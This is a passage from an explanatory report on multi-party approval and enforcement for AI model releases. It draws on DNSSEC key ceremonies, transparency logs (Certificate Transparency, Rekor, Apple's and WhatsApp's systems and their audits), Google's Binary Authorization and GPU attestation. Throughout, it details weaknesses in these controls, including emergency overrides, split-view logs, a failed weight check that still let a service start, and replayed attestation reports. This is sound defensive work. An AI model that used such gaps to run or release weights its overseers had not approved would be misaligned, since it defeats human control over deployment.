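1. Beforehand, staff write a script of every step. Verisign sends a file with the public keys it wants signed, and staff confirm the file's hash through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
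2. The administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together, because neither may enter alone. The safes are in a locked cage inside the room.
3. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the HSMs. The other opens the safe that contains the crypto officers' deposit boxes. Opening a box takes two keys, one from the officer and one from the administrator.
4. Participants check the seals and serial numbers on the bags that hold the equipment and the officers' smart cards.
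5. The administrator starts a laptop from a DVD, so that nobody can have altered its operating system since the last ceremony without replacing the disc.
6. Three officers' cards activate the HSM.
7. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the file so that everyone can compare it with the copy on the laptop. Alternatively, the software can trace the file back to the previous request.
8. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the coming quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive slots overlap.
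9. The administrator deactivates the HSM. Before anyone leaves, participants seal the equipment and cards in bags and return them to the safes.

Witnesses record their initials and the time on the script as the ceremony proceeds, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). IANA then publishes almost all the material from the ceremony. For the ceremony of August 12, 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes the annotated script, the logs, footage from three cameras, and the laptop's operating system with its hash.

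Each HSM contains the whole key and requires three cards before using it, so this arrangement is not threshold signing. A flaw in the HSM could expose the key even if every officer is honest. IANA does use secret sharing for its backups. Seven other volunteers each keep a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and recovery takes five shares. The higher threshold makes sense because IANA should rarely need the backups and can tolerate a slow recovery.

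### When a ceremony goes wrong

Small problems are common during ceremonies. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a crypto officer said that one ceremony was the first in two years without an exception to the script. The internal witness records such exceptions, and the administrator decides how to proceed.

A larger problem came in February 2020, when staff doing routine maintenance the day before a ceremony in El Segundo found that a faulty lock was blocking access to one of the safes. IANA announced that the service would continue without interruption and that the Virginia site could host the ceremony if necessary (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two days drilling out the lock. The ceremony took place on February 16, four days late. The signatures were for the quarter beginning April 1, so IANA had more than six weeks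 to spare.

Crypto officers could not travel to the April 2020 ceremony because of the pandemic, so four of them sent their deposit box keys to IANA. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* describes how staff then stood in for them. To delay the next ceremony, the staff signed enough keys to last nine months instead of three. The ceremony in February 2021 covered another nine months.

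IANA probably had no better option, since letting the signatures expire would have broken DNSSEC for everyone who relied on it. But the officers are there partly so that ICANN's staff can't use the key by themselves, and for one ceremony the staff had everything they needed to do so, though the public still had the recording. Any organization that writes a strict threshold rule should decide in advance what it will do when the holders can't come, because the key may be only as secure as the emergency procedure.

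Hardware caused the longest delay. In April 2023, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) announced that the manufacturer of its HSMs was leaving the business. Those devices could not transfer the root key to another company's. IANA still generated a planned replacement key on them that month, but later retired it, bought HSMs from a different vendor and generated another key in April 2024. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that IANA published the new key in January 2025 and planned to start signing with it in October 2026, to allow time for it to reach computers around the world.

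The switch took place on October 11, two and a half years after the key was created. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says the switch went as planned but ICANN had received reports of some affected systems. An AI company can avoid much of this trouble if its own servers check the signatures, but an HSM that doesn't allow a key to be exported can lock the company in just as firmly.

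### What carries over to AI releases

A full ceremony for every model update would be slow. The August 2026 ceremony had a four-hour slot, so nine people would spend 36 working hours on it, not counting travel and preparation. A company that updated a model every working day would need about 9,000 hours a year, or four to five full-time employees. A large AI company could afford the staff. The bigger problems would be that each urgent fix would have to wait half a day, and that people who repeat the same ritual 250 times a year would probably stop paying attention.

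DNSSEC offers a partial solution by separating a rarely used key from the keys for daily work. An AI company could hold a ceremony to create the approvers' keys and to change the list of approvers. The approvers could then sign individual releases from their own offices with hardware tokens.

However, the division works for DNSSEC because the daily work is fairly routine. The crypto officers authorize Verisign's keys without seeing what Verisign will later sign, and the domain list is public, so outsiders can spot errors. At an AI company, deciding whether a model is safe enough is the hard part. If a quarterly ceremony only authorized the release team's key, that team could approve any model for three months. So the threshold has to apply to the release itself, at least for new models and major updates.

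The ceremony's checks are also mechanical. Participants can see whether a seal is intact and hear whether two hashes match, so more witnesses make an error less likely. Approvers can't judge a model by its hash, so they have to rely on test results, often from the same team. Adding approvers who all read the same report does little to make their judgments independent.

Some of the practices transfer well to AI companies. Confirming the hash through a second channel means signers don't rely solely on the shared web page in the earlier calculation. Outside witnesses make it harder for staff to depart from the procedure unnoticed, although an AI company would have to keep more information confidential than IANA does.

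Signing fallback options in advance could also help. The August 2026 logs list separate runs for going ahead with the root key change, extending the existing phase and backing out, so a reversal would not have required an emergency ceremony. An AI company could likewise keep an approved older version ready, as long as it still considers that version safe.

A blocked signature is also usually less disruptive for an AI company than for DNSSEC. DNSSEC needs new signatures to keep working, so IANA is under pressure to sign even when the proper people are missing. When an AI company can't approve a new model, its customers can usually keep using the old one, so the company can accept more delay and set a higher threshold for new models than it would for an essential service. The exception is a fix for a dangerous model that is already running. In that case, one person should be able to take the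 model offline, even if putting a repaired version back takes three signers.

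## Public logs that expose unapproved releases

Requiring several signers does not help if enough of them collude, and a thief with the signing key can produce valid signatures. In either case, the company might never learn that a model was released. A transparency log makes such releases harder to hide. It is a public record that its operator can add to, and readers can detect any deletion or change. If machines run only models that appear in the log, anyone who releases a model has to leave a permanent public entry.

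### The DigiNotar breach

The idea comes from web security. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate. In 2011, browsers trusted dozens of certificate authorities, any of which could issue a certificate for any site. That summer an intruder broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one for google.com to intercept Gmail connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

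DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The false Google certificate worked for about seven weeks, until a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used. Other browsers gave no warning because the signature was valid. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

Google had never requested the certificate and could have recognized it as false immediately, but had no way of seeing it. Google engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, which became a published specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and website owners can search the logs for certificates in their own names. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without evidence of logging. An intruder can still issue a false certificate, but browsers will reject it unless it is published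 in a log, where the real owner may see it.

### Checking a log with a few hashes

Certificate Transparency uses a hash tree so that readers can use a log with a million entries without downloading all of it. Sentry uses the same structure to hash a large model in pieces.

Suppose a log has eight entries, and the third is the toy model's manifest, which hashed to 64. The operator combines the hashes in pairs using the same toy rule as before. For example, 64 and 31 give 64 + 2 × 31 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 97. The operator then combines the results in pairs until one hash remains.

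| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | 10, 25, 64, 31, 7, 52, 18, 90 |
| Pairs | 60, 29, 14, 4 |
| Groups of four | 21, 22 |
| Root | 65 |

The last hash, 65, is the root. The operator signs it together with the number of entries and publishes the result.

To prove that the log includes the toy model, the operator sends the hashes 31, 60 and 22. A checker combines the manifest's hash, 64, with 31 to get 29, then 60 with 29 to get 21, then 21 with 22 to get 65, which matches the signed root. An altered manifest with the hash 67 would produce 32, then 27, then 71, so the check would fail.

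Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries contains 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256, so a developer can easily store it alongside a model that takes up terabytes.

Readers also need to know that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a reader saved the root, 21, when the log had four entries. The operator now sends one hash, 22, and the reader combines 21 with 22 to get the current root, 65. Since the new root is computed from the old one, the first four entries have not changed. Checking growth from other sizes, such as from five entries to eight, takes a few more hashes, but about 20 are enough for a log of a million entries.

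### One log, two versions

These proofs do not detect an operator who keeps two versions of the log. Suppose the operator shows a company's servers a log in which the third entry is 67 and the root is 71, and shows everyone else the log with the root 65. Both logs are valid trees, so every proof passes. The servers load the altered model while the public sees only the entry for the original.

Two readers could expose this "split view" by comparing roots, because an honest log of eight entries has only one root. But a server in a data center and a researcher at a university have no particular reason to contact each other, so witnesses do the checking for them. A witness is an independent organization that stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after verifying a proof that the new log extends the old one. Servers can then reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

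If servers require signatures from only two of five witnesses, the operator can show one version of the log to two witnesses and another to two others, and none of them will notice. With a 3-of-5 rule, two versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. With a 4-of-5 rule, at least three would have to sign both, but the log would stall whenever two witnesses were offline.

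A witness does not need to read the entries, so someone else, usually called a monitor, has to look for entries that should not be there. Google does this for certificates issued in its own name.

Even Certificate Transparency depends heavily on trust in the log operators. Apple requires the logs it accepts not to show conflicting views to different parties, but it can act on a violation only after somebody catches it. Browsers accept an operator's signed promise to add a certificate to the log, without looking up every certificate. Sachde, who proposes running logs on protected hardware, explains that browsers ask for two promises so that one dishonest operator cannot deceive them alone, and that collusion would become easier if there were many more operators.

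### Rekor and signed models

Sigstore records software and model signatures in a log called Rekor, which is also a hash tree. Each entry contains a developer's signature and certificate and a hash of the signed statement, but never the weights.

The developer can then watch for entries under its own identity. If an intruder takes over its login account and signs a corrupted model, the developer will see a signature it did not make. This helps only if users require a log entry, because the OMS format also accepts signatures made with an ordinary company key, which need not appear in any log.

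An entry in Rekor establishes that a particular identity had signed a particular file by a particular date. It is not evidence that a model is safe or approved, because Rekor's operators do not judge what people submit. The identity may be an employee's email address, which then becomes permanently public. A company can avoid exposing an address by having an automated job sign the model, but then the log contains no evidence of a human decision.

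The logged date may become more valuable if someone breaks the signature algorithm. A forger could then backdate a new signature, but could not insert it into the old part of the tree without changing roots that witnesses had already saved. Signatures logged before the break would remain good evidence as long as the hash function remained secure. Given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, companies have some reason to log their existing signatures soon.

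### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple wants to show that its own staff cannot read what users send, so it has to show which software its servers run.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system in which each server gives the user's device a hardware-signed report of its software. The device compares the report with a public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. If an Apple engineer started a server with unlogged software, that server could not read users' requests.

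Apple logs hashes of all the code that runs on the servers. It promises to publish every production software image, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of logging it, or when a relevant update is available if that is sooner. Apple's list of what it will publish does not mention model weights or system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. The servers protect the weights from tampering, but outsiders can use the log to learn much more about the software than about the model it runs.

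Apple has worked hard to get people to read the log. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* presents tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the software and run it with demonstration models. Apple also offers up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the servers' reports do not cover, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

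In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Because Apple no longer owns all the buildings, it also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in the system, according to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*. Google has a comparable system, Private AI Compute, and NCC Group (2025) included its transparency log in a review.

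The device does the checking, but Apple writes the device's software, so a user who suspects Apple might cheat would have to trust that it had not changed the check in an update. Apple would find it hard to do this to everyone without researchers noticing. That constrains Apple, but less than the mathematics might suggest.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. This makes AI features such as summaries of unread messages difficult to offer, because the models are too large to run on a phone. Meta's Private Processing system therefore runs them in protected virtual machines whose memory Meta's staff should not be able to read. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the public log of the system's releases.

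Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated in October 2026, describes the release process:

1. Meta archives the new item, such as a software image or a set of weights.
2. It sends the item's hash to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log and returns a signature with a timestamp.
4. Meta stores that signature with the item, so that machines can check it later.
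5. Meta releases the item to researchers, if it is of a type that Meta shares.

Before a phone sends any messages, it checks that the software on the first server it contacts has a valid log entry. That server makes the same check on the servers that run the models. Those servers load weights and system prompts only after comparing them with their log entries.

Meta logs more kinds of items than Apple lists, including models, system prompts, thresholds for content checks and a list of trending topics. But for models and prompts, the public gets only the hash.

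| Item | Apple | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Apple logs hashes and publishes the images | Meta logs hashes and gives the images to eligible researchers |
| Model weights | Not on Apple's list | Meta logs hashes and keeps the weights private |
| System prompts | Not on Apple's list | Meta logs hashes and keeps the text private |
| Hardware | Ledger of the Google Cloud machines | Meta logs the identities of authorized processors |

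Neither log contains users' messages.

WhatsApp's system is the closer of the two to a release rule for AI models, since a server is supposed to refuse any weights that are not in the log. Cloudflare makes sure that entries are unique, timestamped and in sequence, but it does not decide whether a model should run. Anyone at Meta with permission to submit a hash can get one signed, so the log records what Meta released, not whether the right people approved it.

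### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to review Private Processing before launch. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes an assessment of 115 person-days. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues and rates eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta had fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four by launch. The other eight were of low or informational severity.

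Six of the 28 issues directly concern the log. The severities and outcomes below come from the full text of the review by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025).

| Problem | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries never expired | Informational | Resolved |
| Phones and servers did not check which log an entry came from | High | Resolved |
| A server could start even if the check on its weights or prompts failed | Low | Resolved |
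| Outsiders could not rebuild the software images from source code | High | Partly resolved |
| Hashes of weights and prompts ignored file names | Low | Unresolved |
| Readers had to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite the log | Informational | Unresolved |

The expiry problem meant that a server could go back to old software with known security holes and still pass every check, because the old entry remained valid. Trail of Bits rated this as informational, while *Security and Privacy Assessment*, the full NCC Group report (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), listed the missing freshness check among its three most notable findings. NCC Group's view seems right for a release rule, since an approval that never expires lets someone bring back a version the company has abandoned. After the fix, entries for the virtual machines' software lasted three weeks. Meta now sets different limits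 for different items, and entries for models last for months.

The high-severity problem with the source of entries arose because Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta. Some were test logs with few access controls and no monitoring. An insider could have registered malicious software in a test log, and phones would have accepted the entry. Meta fixed this by giving phones and servers a list of trusted logs, or "namespaces". Hess and colleagues also wanted each connection to accept only the type of server it expected. According to the October 2026 white paper, phones accept only the front-end service's own namespace, which suggests that Meta has since tightened the rule.

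The simplest mistake was in the start-up settings. When the reviewers altered a logged file so that it no longer matched its hash, the checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta corrected the settings, and tests then showed that the service no longer started after such an error.

Trail of Bits rated this problem low, which makes sense for a system meant to protect messages, since weights and prompts are not supposed to contain code that could leak them. In a system meant to stop unapproved models, it would be about the worst possible fault, because the failed check is the one that should block them. A problem with file names would also be more serious in such a system. The OMS manifest lists each file with its hash, but Meta's method hashed only the files' contents, in alphabetical order of their names. Someone could therefore rename files after a review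 without changing the logged hash. Hess and colleagues list this problem as resolved in their summary but as unresolved in their detailed results, where Meta replies that private files cannot run unlogged code and that access controls limit the risk.

### Rebuilding the software

A hash in a log is of limited use if nobody can tell what the file does. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions that are much harder to understand. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. A reviewer can then read the source and be confident that it describes what the servers run.

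Meta's images did not allow this. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's own security staff would probably never have discovered. The log would have contained a hash that reflected the change, but that hash would have looked like any other.

Meta responded with automated builds, tighter control over the components it uses, and more open-source software. These changes should make it much harder for one engineer to insert something unnoticed, but when the reviewers checked the fixes in May 2025, outsiders still could not rebuild the complete images. In 2026 Trail of Bits wrote that full reproducibility "remains challenging". Bakos Lang and colleagues asked for more than reproducible builds, arguing that fully verifiable transparency would require all files to be open source.

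Hess and colleagues also recommended requiring two people from independent teams to publish a hash. One would be responsible for the change, and the other, from security, would confirm that the hash came from a recorded, automated build. A log records whatever an authorized person submits. Two-party control addresses this weakness, which better cryptography cannot fix.

### Trusting Cloudflare

Cloudflare signs and timestamps each entry in WhatsApp's transparency log separately, without a hash tree linking the entries. Readers therefore have no short proof that old entries haven't been changed or removed. If Cloudflare gave two researchers different versions of an old entry, the researchers would have to compare their copies entry by entry to notice.

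Hess and colleagues suggested linking each entry to the one before it, and eventually adopting a hash tree or an existing system such as Rekor. Meta replied that cheating already requires two companies to collude and that future versions would rely less on trust. The October 2026 white paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party". Such a log is hard to defend in a system promoted as not requiring users to trust Meta, especially since hash trees have been standard in web security for more than a decade.

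Cloudflare provides some protection, since it has a reputation to lose and little to gain from helping Meta deceive WhatsApp users. But Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with those users. Neither firm examined Cloudflare's systems, so the reviews provide little evidence of how well it guards the signing key.

Even so, the reviews are fairly good evidence that outside scrutiny is useful. The two firms found dangerous mistakes in a well-funded system, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. An AI company should probably not expect to get a release log right on the first attempt either.

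### Exposure comes late

Requiring a log entry will block a model loaded by accident or by an intruder without access to the log. It will not stop an insider who can add an entry, although the log will expose the release. Hess and colleagues describe WhatsApp's standard as "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a while as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually.

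Apple may wait up to 90 days before it publishes a software image. Meta says it may also hold back images, typically for up to 90 days, when they contain security fixes that other companies have not yet announced. With a three-week expiry, a malicious image could be logged, used and retired before any outsider could inspect it. Hess and colleagues recommended a firm limit on the delay and a hired reviewer to examine any image that Meta has to hold back for longer.

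For a privacy system, late discovery may still be a good deterrent, because an insider who wants to read messages usually also wants to avoid getting caught. It is less useful against the release of a dangerous model, because most of the harm might come in the first few days, and weights that have been made public can't be recalled.

Someone also has to read the log. An AI company could do part of this automatically by comparing every new entry with its list of approved releases and raising an alarm when one has no match. This would catch a thief who used the company's key, but not executives who bypassed the approvers, since they could tell staff to ignore the alarm.

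Outsiders could detect an unapproved release only if the log contained the approvers' signatures as well as hashes, since a hash looks the same whether or not anyone approved the release. Most users would never check the log, but because everyone relies on the same one, a few competent monitors can protect them all. Even a competent monitor, however, cannot rule out a backdoor by examining the weights.

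### Models a company keeps secret

AI companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before announcing it, and they have commercial and security reasons not to describe it in public. One compromise is to log only a hash, which protects the weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash, and only people who already have the same files could recognize it. WhatsApp's summarizer, for example, used one of Meta's openly available Llama models at the time of NCC Group's review, so its weights were already public.

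System prompts need a little more care because they are short, so someone with a leaked draft could hash likely variations until one matched the logged hash. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep that number private.

Even if a company logs only hashes, competitors can see when and how often it adds them, and might infer that a new model is on the way. The company could hide this by logging every checkpoint, including those it never intends to use, but then the log would no longer show which ones it released.

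In return for this small loss of secrecy, the company creates evidence that it cannot later rewrite. If an internal model causes harm, investigators who obtain the weights can confirm that they match a log entry and see when the company made that entry. Until then, the public can learn almost nothing from the hash, which does not show what the model can do, who approved it or what they approved it for.

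The log also does not reveal a model that the company never logged. WhatsApp's log works because millions of phones refuse to connect to a server without a valid entry. When a company's staff use a model on its servers, no outsider's device is involved, so outsiders cannot tell an unlogged model from one that does not exist. To find an unlogged model, an independent party such as a regulator would need enough access to compare the models on those servers with the log.

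## Making hardware and serving systems refuse unapproved weights

A log reveals an unapproved release only after it has happened. Preventing one requires machines that refuse to run unapproved weights. Every machine has an administrator who might be able to bypass this check, so a good enforcement point makes it hard for any one administrator to do so.

### Google's check before software starts

Google has used such a check on its ordinary software for years. Its services, including Search and YouTube, run on Borg, which assigns programs to machines. The company launches more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

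Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains how the check, BAB, works. By default, at least one engineer other than the author reviews each code change. An isolated build system then compiles the program and signs a provenance statement that lists its sources and hashes. When somebody asks Borg to run the program, BAB compares the program and its settings with a written policy. If they comply, Borg starts the program and issues it the cryptographic credentials that the program needs to get data from other services. Otherwise, Borg does not start it, even if the person who asked has permission to run it.

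Google designed BAB to stop any one employee from reaching users' data by putting unreviewed code into production. It also stops an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. Engineers can't quietly relax a policy either, because policy changes are code changes that need review.

Each policy applies to a service, so the same program can be subject to different rules in different services. This would suit AI releases well, since a company could allow a checkpoint on its test servers and refuse it on the servers that handle customer requests.

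Kubernetes, an open-source relative of Borg that many companies use to manage their programs, does not do checks like this automatically. The payments company Block found that Kubernetes would run a program no matter who had built it or whether someone had swapped it. Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ* describes the signature check its engineers added.

A model's weights often sit in separate files that a program loads after it starts, so checking the program alone would miss swapped weights. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google was starting to sign a provenance statement for each model, which ties the model to the automated account that trained it. Google could then check all its models against the expected signing keys, so that no insider could change the weights without detection. This would detect changed weights rather than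 refuse to run them, and an automated signature doesn't record anyone's approval.

### Emergencies and exemptions

Google's developers can override BAB in an emergency. During an outage, the company's first priority is to restore the service, which may require running code that nobody has reviewed. The override is also a backup in case BAB itself breaks and blocks everything. To use it, a developer sets an emergency flag and enters a justification. BAB logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

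An AI company should be wary of copying Google's override. A 3-of-5 rule for releases provides little protection if one developer can start an unapproved model by typing a reason. Google accepts this risk because an outage hurts users immediately, but an AI company can usually avoid an outage by continuing to serve the old model.

BAB also has standing exemptions. Services can opt out of blocking if they have a good enough reason, though Google says this is rare, and services without access to sensitive data can turn BAB off. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, notably the repeated small changes in developing machine-learning code. It uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't say what they are. The exemption is understandable, but machine-learning development is where an AI company keeps most of its unapproved models.

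At least once a day, BAB checks whether running programs meet the current policy. This catches programs started with the emergency flag and programs whose policy has changed since they started. BAB then notifies the owners and leaves them to fix the problem.

Google introduced these checks gradually and at first only recorded violations. Lees and Chuvakin write that this left the operations team spending more time fixing problems than preventing them, so new projects now usually start with blocking turned on. An AI company with few models to serve could probably block violations from the start.

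### Encrypted weights and conditional keys

A deployment check doesn't encrypt the weights in storage, so an administrator who copies them to a machine outside the system can run them there. If the company stores the weights only in encrypted form, a machine without the key can't run them, even if it has no deployment check.

Suppose the company encrypts the toy model's weights, 13, 7, 30 and 5, by adding the secret numbers 41, 88, 16 and 73. The stored file contains 54, 95, 46 and 78, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know the secret numbers. Real encryption uses a short key to scramble a file of any size.

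OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) was an early public call for GPUs that could prove they were genuine and for weights that stayed encrypted until a GPU loaded them. OpenAI also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that only chips belonging to authorized parties could decrypt a model. It pointed out that the owner of a very sensitive key can keep it offline, whereas weights have to be on connected machines to be useful.

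OpenAI was mainly worried about theft. But whoever controls the decryption key also controls when the model can run, so the same technology could enforce a release decision.

The key service needs to know what software is running on the machine that requests a key. It finds out through remote attestation, the kind of hardware-signed report that Apple's servers send to users' devices. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a typical sequence:

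1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and signs the software that will run them. The owner gives the key service the decryption key and a policy that lists acceptable hardware and software.
2. The data center's operator starts that software in a protected virtual machine.
3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The machine returns signed reports from its main processor (CPU) and its GPU, which cover the firmware, the software and the random number.
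5. The verifier compares the reports with the policy. It rejects old reports, unexpected software or firmware, and machines with security features turned off.
6. The key service sends the key through a secure channel, and the machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The random number prevents someone from reusing an old report. Suppose the approved software hashes to 22, the firmware hashes to 9 and the verifier sends 58. Under the toy rule, the list 22, 9, 58 gives 22 + 18 + 174 = 214, which leaves a hash of 20, and the hardware signs that hash. If an administrator later installs different software and replays the old report, it fails because the verifier has sent a new number, say 31, and the correct hash is now 36.

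The verifier also has to know that the signature came from a real GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that an NVIDIA Hopper GPU creates a new signing key each time it starts, and that this key depends on measurements of the GPU's boot hardware. A permanent identity key inside the GPU signs the new key, and a chain of certificates connects the identity key to NVIDIA.

Someone who broke the algorithm behind these permanent keys could forge a GPU's signature, send a false report, and receive a real decryption key. A key that the manufacturer built into a chip is also harder to replace than a key on a server.

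### Turning key release into a release rule

NVIDIA's sequence verifies that the right software is running on the right hardware, but not that anyone approved the model. A company would have to add that check, for instance by having the key service require the approvers' signatures before it first releases a model's key. Each version would also need its own key, because otherwise approving one version would unlock the others.

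Key release protects only encrypted models. An employee with an unencrypted checkpoint doesn't need a key and could load it on any machine whose software accepts it, so the serving software also has to check for a valid approval. Attestation lets someone outside the machine confirm that the software includes this check and that no administrator has removed it.

The technique is most useful when a developer's model runs on a customer's own hardware, which is the use NVIDIA proposes. The customer's administrators can start the machine, switch it off or cut its network connection, but they never get the key or the readable weights.

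NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties, including a model provider, a platform operator and a key-release authority. A company that serves its own model may fill all three roles. The design then protects against a rogue administrator only if different people hold these roles and no manager can take over the others' accounts.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, malicious software from the model provider, bugs in the program that runs the model, or physical attacks. It also does not protect against side channels, which leak information indirectly through things like timing or power use. Fortanix's *Confidential AI for AI Model Owners*, an advertisement for a product of this kind, is less careful and promises that no "privileged insider" can access the weights. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's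 warning, since the key-release administrator is a privileged insider.

### What current chips protect

Running software in such protected hardware is called confidential computing. CPUs have offered it for longer than GPUs, and OpenAI called the GPU version "nascent" in 2024.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, at least on a single GPU. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the extra work is encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and a larger model does more calculation per piece of data transferred.

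Large models need many GPUs, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVLink, the direct link between NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 GPUs, was unprotected. Secure traffic therefore had to take a slower route through the host computer. NVIDIA later added a mode that covers eight GPUs together, but removed NVLink encryption from it to improve performance.

The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links. Researchers disagree about whether it also encrypts the GPU's memory, where the weights sit while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, but it includes no tests of the chips because no cloud company offered them in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations control access to the memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights on every read would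 be too slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights in GPU memory only as "protected". *CloakLM* is probably right, since it is more recent than *Confidential LLM Inference* and gives an engineering reason. The difference matters for a release rule mainly if someone can physically tamper with the chips.

Outsiders have trouble settling such questions because NVIDIA's system is proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes it as highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct the design, and they reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA.

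NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection in the rack and is the first to offer confidential computing at this scale. NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, NVIDIA claims that its confidential computing reaches up to 98% of unprotected performance, which is a best-case figure from the seller.

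The blogger elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data center that hold them. This matters for a company that uses several kinds of chip, because an administrator who wants to run an unapproved model will look for the machines without attestation.

### Chips that run only signed code

An ordinary GPU executes its host computer's commands, so whoever controls the host can run any program on the GPU. In a stricter design, the GPU itself rejects unsigned programs.

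The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies, wants those companies to be able to adopt this design by 2028 or 2029. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, RAND's term for protection that could plausibly withstand the most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements.

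The draft places the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks with as little software as possible. Control SI-7(15) requires the AI chips there to check the signature on all code before running it, including the chip's firmware and the small programs that carry out a model's calculations. The control builds on a NIST rule for checking signatures before installation. Checking again at execution makes it harder to alter a program after it is installed.

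Several other controls support this one. The chip accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, even from an attacker with full control of the host. It verifies its own start-up and can report the result through remote attestation. It also restricts which parts of its memory the host can read, and the host can't override this.

SI-7(15) covers code, and weights are data, so a chip that runs only signed code will still run an unapproved model unless that code checks that the weights are approved. If the code does this, nobody can remove the check without getting the replacement code signed.

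Thiergart and colleagues identify several gaps in current chips. Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in the CPU could also undermine the GPU's protection. OpenAI had already noted that CPU confidential computing technologies "had their share of vulnerabilities". Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, which is a serious omission when the attacker may work in the data center.

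Another gap is that a compromised host might run approved programs in an order that leaks the weights, even though each may be harmless by itself. The draft suggests having the firmware enforce an approved sequence, or merging the steps into larger programs that experts have checked as a whole. It is not clear that either approach is practical for training or for research on how models work.

Ascend-CC, a research design published in 2024, removes the need to trust the CPU, which suggests that the first gap is fixable. But chip makers need years to add such features, and the draft lists whether suitable chips will be available in time as an open question. Vera Rubin doesn't settle that question, because encrypting every link in a rack protects data in transit but doesn't by itself make a GPU independent of its CPU or resistant to someone with physical access.

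The rule would also slow researchers down. The draft bans interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, so a researcher who wants to examine a model's weights would have to get each program tested and signed first. Thiergart and colleagues would let AI-generated experiments run in confined environments outside the enclaves, with less review. This seems a sensible compromise, but the strict rule would then cover only some of the company's computers.

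### Checking the model that is running

A check at loading time can't detect a model that someone alters or replaces later. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend periodically comparing the hashes of served models with reference hashes. They also want an independent party to verify that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint.

They would prefer the comparison to go through a hardware-enforced channel, because a compromised server could otherwise run the altered toy model, which hashes to 43, and report the expected 40. With attestation, the checker can confirm that the program computing the hash is genuine and that it read the weights in use.

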